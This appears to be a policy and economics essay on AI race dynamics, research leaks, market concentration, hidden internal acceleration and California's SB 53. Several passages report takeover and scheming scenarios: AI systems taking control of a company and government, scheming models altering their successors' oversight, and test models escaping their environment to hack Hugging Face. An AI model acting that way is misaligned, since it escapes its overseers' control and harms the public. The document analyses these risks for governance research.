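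The size of the software explosion also matters. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, the explosion fizzles out after improving effective compute a thousandfold, which is about three years of ordinary progress. The leader would then have to wait years for new chip factories, and a follower six months behind could catch up in software long before the first factory opened.

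In their fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in building chips. The leader might then use its temporary advantage to gain a lasting advantage in hardware. This seems the most likely route to a decisive advantage for a single company, but it requires a large software explosion, few leaks and a very quick start in the physical world.

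### Does a capability gap turn into power?

An invention gives its owner power only after someone has built enough of it and put it in the right places. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years from 1945 and didn't conquer the world. Two years into the monopoly, it had only about a dozen bombs. It could have built more, sooner, but it would also have needed the will to use them.

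Kokotajlo's historical comparison skips over the work of turning designs into equipment. Germany's imagined 30-year lead over the world of 1910 includes the aircraft, tanks, trained crews and supporting factories it had in 1939. An AI developer with 30 years of extra research would at first have only designs. Even the German army might have been in trouble in 1910, because the rest of the world couldn't have supplied enough of the right fuel. And the United States fought in Afghanistan from 2001 with far better technology than the Taliban, but left twenty years later without having won.

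A company would also start small. Annual revenue of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of world output, so a company that size would have to double about ten times to match the world economy, and others would notice well before then. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a firm in private hands. If he was right, a decisive advantage would more plausibly go to a state that had taken over a leading developer, which is the case Christiano conceded.

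Kokotajlo imagines a company taking control of the American government without fighting it, through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery". He thinks the company's own AI systems would probably have taken control of the company first. Davidson and colleagues similarly warn that the heads of a leading project could use AI to carry out a coup. Small groups have seized large states before. One of Kokotajlo's examples is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and controlled the Aztec capital two years later. But Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and his weapons couldn't shorten the time he needed to win them over.

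Hacking and persuasion need no new factories, so they are the quickest ways to turn a software lead into power. They may not need superintelligence either. Eric Drexler, quoted by Issawiki, finds it extremely implausible that high-level AI will arrive before AI that a clever, well-funded group could use decisively. If he is right, a fairly brief lead in one dangerous skill could matter more than a long lead on an average of benchmarks. It is unclear whether an advantage in hacking would last once defenders found the intrusion and started repairing their systems.

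Other countries could also act before a lead becomes dominance. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* suggests that the American allies who help to make advanced chips could offer them in exchange for access to frontier AI, which would amount to a leak that the leader had agreed to. The allies might still fear that the United States would break the agreement once it had superintelligence and no longer needed their chips. Davidson raises the idea of "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew their access. The United States would have to accept this while it still depended on the chips, because it would have much less reason to do so afterwards.

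## Do leaks prevent a winner-take-all market?

In a *winner-take-all market*, one company ends up with nearly all of the sales or profits, and its competitors can't earn enough to keep up. An AI developer could win its market this way without gaining military or political control. Google, for example, has handled most of the world's web searches for two decades but can't coerce a government. Conversely, a state could gain a decisive military advantage from AI while several companies still shared the civilian market.

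### How one company could take the market

Research that a company keeps private makes its models better or cheaper to run, so customers buy more from it. The company spends the revenue on more chips to run more agents and experiments, which produce further private gains.

This loop leads to monopoly only if each round adds more than the one before. As an invented example, suppose a company starts 10% more efficient than its rival. If every round adds 80% as much as the previous one, its advantage levels off near 50%. If every round adds 120% as much, the advantage grows until the rival gives up. But if the rival in that second case copies half of each new gain before the company can build on it, each round adds only 60% as much as the last. The advantage then levels off near 25%, so even a partial leak prevents a monopoly.

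Leaks weaken every step of the loop, but each step also contains something they can't reach.

| Step | What leaks do | What they leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Private research improves the model | Rivals get the same methods later | The months before the leak |
| A better model brings revenue | Rivals sell something similar and push prices down | Contracts, reputation and customers' habits |
| Revenue buys compute | Lower prices leave less money for chips | Money from investors, and chips the leader already has |
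| Compute speeds up research | Rivals learn which experiments to skip | The number of agents and experiments the leader can run |

Most of the last column concerns money and chips. Mertens and colleagues attribute most frontier performance to compute and think a company is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to it.

### What memory chips show about learning

Manufacturing companies can also gain a lasting advantage from experience. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, the engineer T. P. Wright found in 1936 that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe was proportional to N^(−1/3), so each doubling of output cut the labour per airframe by about 21%. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow made such learning part of growth theory in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. He thought people learned by solving new problems rather than by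 repeating old ones, so his model tied technological progress to the total amount a society had invested.

If companies learn only from their own production, whoever starts first has lower costs and can drive the others out. If they also learn from each other's production, the first company's advantage is smaller. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured both kinds of learning for 32 makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, from 1974 to 1992. When a chip first goes into production, as much as 90% of output can be unusable, but with experience that share can fall below 10%.

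They found that costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's experience doubled. A chip made by another firm added about 0.3 times as much experience as one the firm made itself. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so firms usually learned more in total from others' chips than from their own. Firms learned as much from rivals abroad as from rivals at home.

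Suppose one firm has made 20% of all chips of a certain type and another has made 5%. If neither learned from anyone else, the larger firm would have four times the smaller firm's experience and 36% lower costs. With the estimated spillovers, it has only 1.3 times the experience and about 8% lower costs. Leaks of this size would remove most of the larger firm's advantage, though an 8% cost difference still matters in a business with thin margins.

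Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. Their alternative assumptions about how buyers respond to prices would change the 8% to between about 6% and 12%. They also couldn't tell how the knowledge travelled between firms, and they note that engineers may have traded some of it fairly, without a loss to either firm.

Experience with one generation of chips was much help with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from the 16K chip to the 64K chip, seven firms entered the market and five left. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that more experience carried over in the production of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, but also that a firm's experience loses value over time.

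This is where the comparison with AI is weakest. If AI research gains compound, a leader's advantage should carry over far better than it did in memory chips. But AI developers can distil a rival's product, which chip makers couldn't do. The semiconductor result is good evidence that partial leaks can greatly reduce a leader's advantage, but we can't use it to work out how much they do so in AI, and nobody seems to have estimated the AI equivalent of the 0.3.

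### Why a secret is hard to sell

A company with a valuable training method can rarely sell it to its rivals before it leaks, for two reasons given in Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they know it, and by then they have it for free. The first buyer can also reproduce it at little cost and undercut the seller.

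AI companies mostly avoid the problem by selling access to their models and keeping the methods secret. Arrow thought secrecy would work only partly, because any productive use of information reveals some of it. He added that information also spreads when staff change employers, and thought the law could only partly prevent leaks.

He doubted that an owner would gain much from using a secret only internally, because others might exploit it better. This seems less true of a developer whose secret speeds up its own research, since internal deployment reveals less than a product on sale.

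### What leaks do to the incentive to innovate

If leaks make research less profitable, companies may do less of it. Suppose a company can spend $600 million to find a method that will earn it an extra $100 million a month until rivals copy it. If copying takes a year, the company earns $1.2 billion, twice what it spent. If copying takes four months, it loses $200 million and would have done better to let someone else find the method. Each month of secrecy is worth $100 million, so the company has good reason to restrict access and delay publication.

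Arrow concluded that private companies would do less research than would be best for society, especially basic research, whose main use is in further research. Secrecy doesn't solve this, because society gains most from an existing method when everyone can use it. But if everyone can use it, nobody earns the money that would have justified finding it. AI companies' enormous spending doesn't contradict Arrow, because he was comparing actual spending with the level that would be best for society.

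Leaks affect leaders and followers differently. Arrow showed that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer does. If a breakthrough would raise a monopolist's earnings from $10 billion to $14 billion a year, the monopolist would gain $4 billion a year, while a newcomer that could use it to take the whole market would gain $14 billion. Today's AI leaders aren't secure, so they also have to innovate to avoid losing what they already earn.

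To overtake the leader, a follower has to add something to what it copies, such as more chips or a discovery of its own. Leaks make this easier because a follower that gets most of the leader's methods can concentrate on the few things it might do better. The frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index suggest that followers often manage this, but the index doesn't show how much leaks helped them.

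Companies can also share research deliberately. In 1987, fourteen leading American chip makers set up Sematech, a research consortium. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, point out that some production knowledge doesn't spill over by itself, which gives firms a reason to form joint ventures. The leading AI developers don't seem to have an equivalent for training methods.

### Close competitors and safety

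Leaks that keep competitors close together may also make them less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

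A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. The table applies the published formulas to two examples with two teams. In the first, differences in capability matter a lot and enmity is high. In the second, skipping precautions matters more than capability, and enmity is lower.

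| What each team knows | Risk of disaster if μ = 2 and e = 1 | Risk of disaster if μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. But more information isn't always worse. In the second example, the teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the 42% risk in the first example rises to 67%.

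These results are about news of a rival's progress. The model doesn't include leaks of methods, but they could be represented as a reduction in the leader's lead. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the risk is 20%. If a leak halves its lead to 0.4, the risk rises to 60%.

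The model assumes that the race has a single winner, so it can't be used to predict whether the AI market will have one. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that everyone knows exactly how risky their choices are, and that teams can't make agreements. The single-winner assumption matters most here. If a company that comes second can still sell a good product, losing is less bad and e is lower. A leak that halved both the leader's lead and e would leave the leader's safety level unchanged. Leaks are therefore most dangerous when companies believe the winner will take everything and the leaks don't change that belief.

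Recent behaviour fits the model only partly. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful AI model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A company in an all-out race presumably wouldn't do that. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, which is what the model would predict (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

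### The market in late 2026

The same prospectus is the best public evidence of how revenue pays for compute. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure nearly quadrupled from a year earlier but fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. The company made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

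Anthropic's buying power still depends more on investors than on customers. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its revenue from 2023 to September 2026 totals about $38 billion, including $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a figure he takes from Bloomberg. The New York Times counted agreements for chips, data centres and computing power worth up to $807 billion over the next decade, though some are conditional. That averages about $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter rate.

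Few companies could make commitments like these, even if they knew every secret method. Most companies that can make them have another large business or very rich backers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion, and SpaceX had agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). These companies could lose AI customers for a while and still be able to buy chips, which may protect competition among the leading companies as much as leaks do.

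Revenue concentration is hard to measure exactly because OpenAI, which has postponed its listing to next year, hasn't published comparable accounts, and Google sells its models as part of a much larger business. But the leaders' positions aren't secure. In June, Axios put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that its lead "could be fleeting". Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew by only 45% in the third, when Mowshowitz thinks it struggled relative to OpenAI. He blames customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of GPT-6 Astra, but mentions claims that seasonal effects contributed.

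Most customers pay Anthropic for what they use, so they can move their spending quickly when a rival's model is better. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the company warned that large customers could reduce their spending or leave. This makes the second step of the loop weaker than it would be if customers were locked in.

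Even so, Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. A company selling shares has a reason to describe its plans in dramatic terms. But if Anthropic's managers believe the claim, they have a strong incentive to prevent leaks, whether or not the market would otherwise be winner-take-all.

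The current market is therefore an oligopoly, with a few large companies of nearly equal ability. Customers can switch between them, so no company can charge much more for a model that a rival can match. But newcomers can't easily enter the market, and the few companies in it can watch each other's prices and releases closely enough to compete less hard without a formal agreement. Some of them also depend on each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic, but they also sell it computing power and resell Claude. Amazon and Google have invested in it too, so Google profits in several ways when one of its main rivals does well.

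Leaks can keep competing companies at a similar level without increasing their number. On average, 18 firms made each type of DRAM in Irwin and Klenow's data, and they learned a lot from each other. Factories have since become far more expensive, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, now make most of the world's supply.

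## From whom is the acceleration hidden?

AI developers can see each other's prices and released models, but they can't directly see how fast a competitor's research is going. People who worry about this often call the acceleration "hidden", which could mean that a company is concealing how capable its best internal model is, how much that model speeds up research, or which methods produced the gains. It might conceal any of these from rivals, governments, the public or some of its own staff.

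The table gives a rough picture of what each group could learn about a leading American developer in late 2026.

| Who | Capability of the internal model | Effect on research speed | Methods behind the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Announcements and gossip, then the product if the company releases it | Published estimates and the impressions of new hires | Some of them, through hiring, conversation and theft |
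| Governments | Voluntary tests, and confidential risk summaries in California | Mostly published estimates | Very little, except through court cases or spying |
| The public | Announcements, and a safety report when the model goes on sale | Published estimates | Whatever the company publishes |
| The company's own staff | Direct experience, if they have access | Internal data and personal impressions | Their own team's work, and other teams' if the company allows it |

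Rivals have a better chance than governments of learning the methods. On research speed, a regulator knows little more than a newspaper reader does.

Even the company doesn't know exactly how fast its research is moving, as the widely varying estimates for Anthropic show. Its staff also may not fully know what an internal model can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that developers may discover some abilities, including harmful ones, only after employees start using the model.

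### Leaks and disclosure

When a rival learns a training method from a new hire, regulators usually don't find out. Outsiders only heard about the slides that an xAI engineer allegedly showed to OpenAI because xAI sued.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up informed the public without revealing the company's methods. Such a number can still help rivals a little, because a research manager who reads that a competitor's models are improving twice as fast has a reason to give more chips to AI agents.

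A company can also inform a government without informing anyone else. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require companies to tell it more about their most capable internal models and how they use and protect them, while keeping that information from rivals and foreign states. Stix and colleagues similarly propose that companies give selected officials a safety report before using a highly advanced model internally. In return, the government might help the companies with energy supplies and security.

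This arrangement gives thieves another target, but a short summary of a model's risks would be worth much less to them than its code. A government could therefore learn a good deal about the dangers without holding anything a rival could train on.

### Why secrecy might be dangerous

Stix and colleagues describe two main dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to do AI research. Such a model could influence its successors if it could change their code, data or oversight systems. The second is that a company could gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

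They also think companies have weaker reasons to make a model safe for their own staff than for customers. An internal failure damages a company's reputation less, and safeguards often make a model less capable. They acknowledge that much of this is speculative, because outsiders know little about internal deployment.

Delaney and Acharya open with a real case from August 2025, when OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but planned not to release it for months. Customers couldn't use the model, but it wasn't a secret, because OpenAI had announced the result. Such a delay can be useful. Delaney and Acharya suggest that security firms could use an unreleased model to find and fix software flaws before attackers can buy anything as good.

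Automation could make real secrecy easier. An AI agent can't resign or call a journalist, and the company running it can record everything it writes and erase its memory. A handful of researchers directing thousands of agents could do work that once needed hundreds of people, any of whom might have leaked it. A worried employee would also have trouble convincing outsiders, because "our AI is speeding up research" sounds like marketing. The employee would probably need logs or examples of the model's work as proof.

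The main objection to this picture is that competition makes secrecy expensive. If rivals sell models that are almost as good and much cheaper, a modest private improvement has limited market value, and a company would struggle to fund a long secret project. Investors want to see revenue and customer growth. The data centres are also too large to conceal, and foreign intelligence services would be looking for signs of a breakthrough.

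Some of these obstacles are weaker than they look. A company can earn revenue from a weaker model while its best one does research. A data centre full of internal agents looks the same from outside as one that serves customers. And if most of the acceleration happened within a few months, the company would need to hide it only for those months.

Competition is a good reason to doubt that a company could conceal a much better model for years, but it does little to reveal training methods. It has a mixed effect on whether companies reveal how fast their research is moving. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic published the proportion of its research that Claude leads, so a company seeking capital may have reason to advertise an acceleration. But its public risk report that August made the speed-up look smaller than the private version did.

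### Who measures the acceleration?

Companies now disclose much more about internal research than they did when Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025. But most of the measures come from the companies themselves, so each company decides what to count and when to publish.

METR's assessment was more independent, but METR depended on Anthropic for data and access. Outside evaluators also have to consider whether a company will invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. There seems to be no comparable outside estimate for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

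### What California requires

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a model. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a partial exception. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

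The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

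| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Publish a report when releasing a new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |
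| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | All frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The framework has to describe how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively internally, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it deals with the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps to itself, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. Stix and colleagues had found that most of the American and European legal texts they reviewed allowed a broader reading of "deploy".

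The quarterly summaries are the part most relevant to a private acceleration, but they cover only *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Faster research doesn't meet this definition by itself. A company might discuss it as a cause of such a risk, but the act doesn't require a figure for research speed or specify what a summary must contain.

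The public can't read the summaries. SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly allows officials to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Lawmakers removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in as revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

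The threshold for reporting incidents is high as well. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this didn't trigger the disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

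SB 53 also protects some employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The new protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A researcher who merely notices that training methods are improving unusually fast would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations. The new provisions also don't protect someone who goes to the press.

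New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) consider SB 53 a useful first step because it produces evidence for later policy. They say California will still have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

A panel that Newsom appointed made more direct proposals in November 2026. CalMatters reports that under these proposals, developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and that the government could limit the use of AI to design AI. The panel also recommended protecting contractors and former employees who report dangers, licensing auditors, and considering whether the state should assign auditors to companies. None of the proposals is law yet.

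The compute figure would show how much computing power a company devotes to automated research, but not how much the automation speeds up the research, since a company could use many chips to run agents and gain little. If the state published the figure, rivals would also learn how the company divides its chips. A confidential filing would avoid that, but officials would need enough expertise to interpret it. The American think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, partly so that the federal government can understand automated AI research.

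### Would new releases reveal it?

A released model shows outsiders what a company could do when it finished the model. How soon they could detect an acceleration depends on how large the acceleration is and how long the company waits to release its models.

Suppose a company sets the frontier, releases models frequently, and releases each one four months after finishing it. Top scores on Epoch AI's index have been rising by about 14 points a year, so if the company's internal pace doubles, it gains an extra 14 points a year. If outsiders need to see scores 5 points above the old trend to be convinced, they will notice a little over eight months after the acceleration began. By then, the company will have made as much progress as it would have made in about 1.4 years at its old pace. If its pace instead rises fivefold, outsiders will notice after about five months, but the company will already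 have made more than two years' worth of progress at its old pace.

Longer delays are possible. Stix and colleagues report that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before release, which would add two months to both results. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024.

A company could also keep releasing models at the old pace. In the doubling example, after a year its newest public model would be eight months old instead of four, and its best internal model would be about 1.3 years of ordinary progress ahead of that public model. The public scores would follow the old trend. Competition might not prevent this, because a company only has to release models good enough to beat what its rivals sell. If the rivals haven't accelerated, customers may see progress only at the rivals' pace.

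The one measured case suggests that public scores are a poor way to detect one company's acceleration. The overall frontier on Epoch's index continued to rise in a roughly straight line while Anthropic, by METR's estimate, was speeding up. The comparison isn't a clean test, because other companies led the index for much of that period, and a company that is catching up can speed up a good deal without changing the overall trend. METR also had scores, unavailable to outsiders, for models that Anthropic hadn't released.
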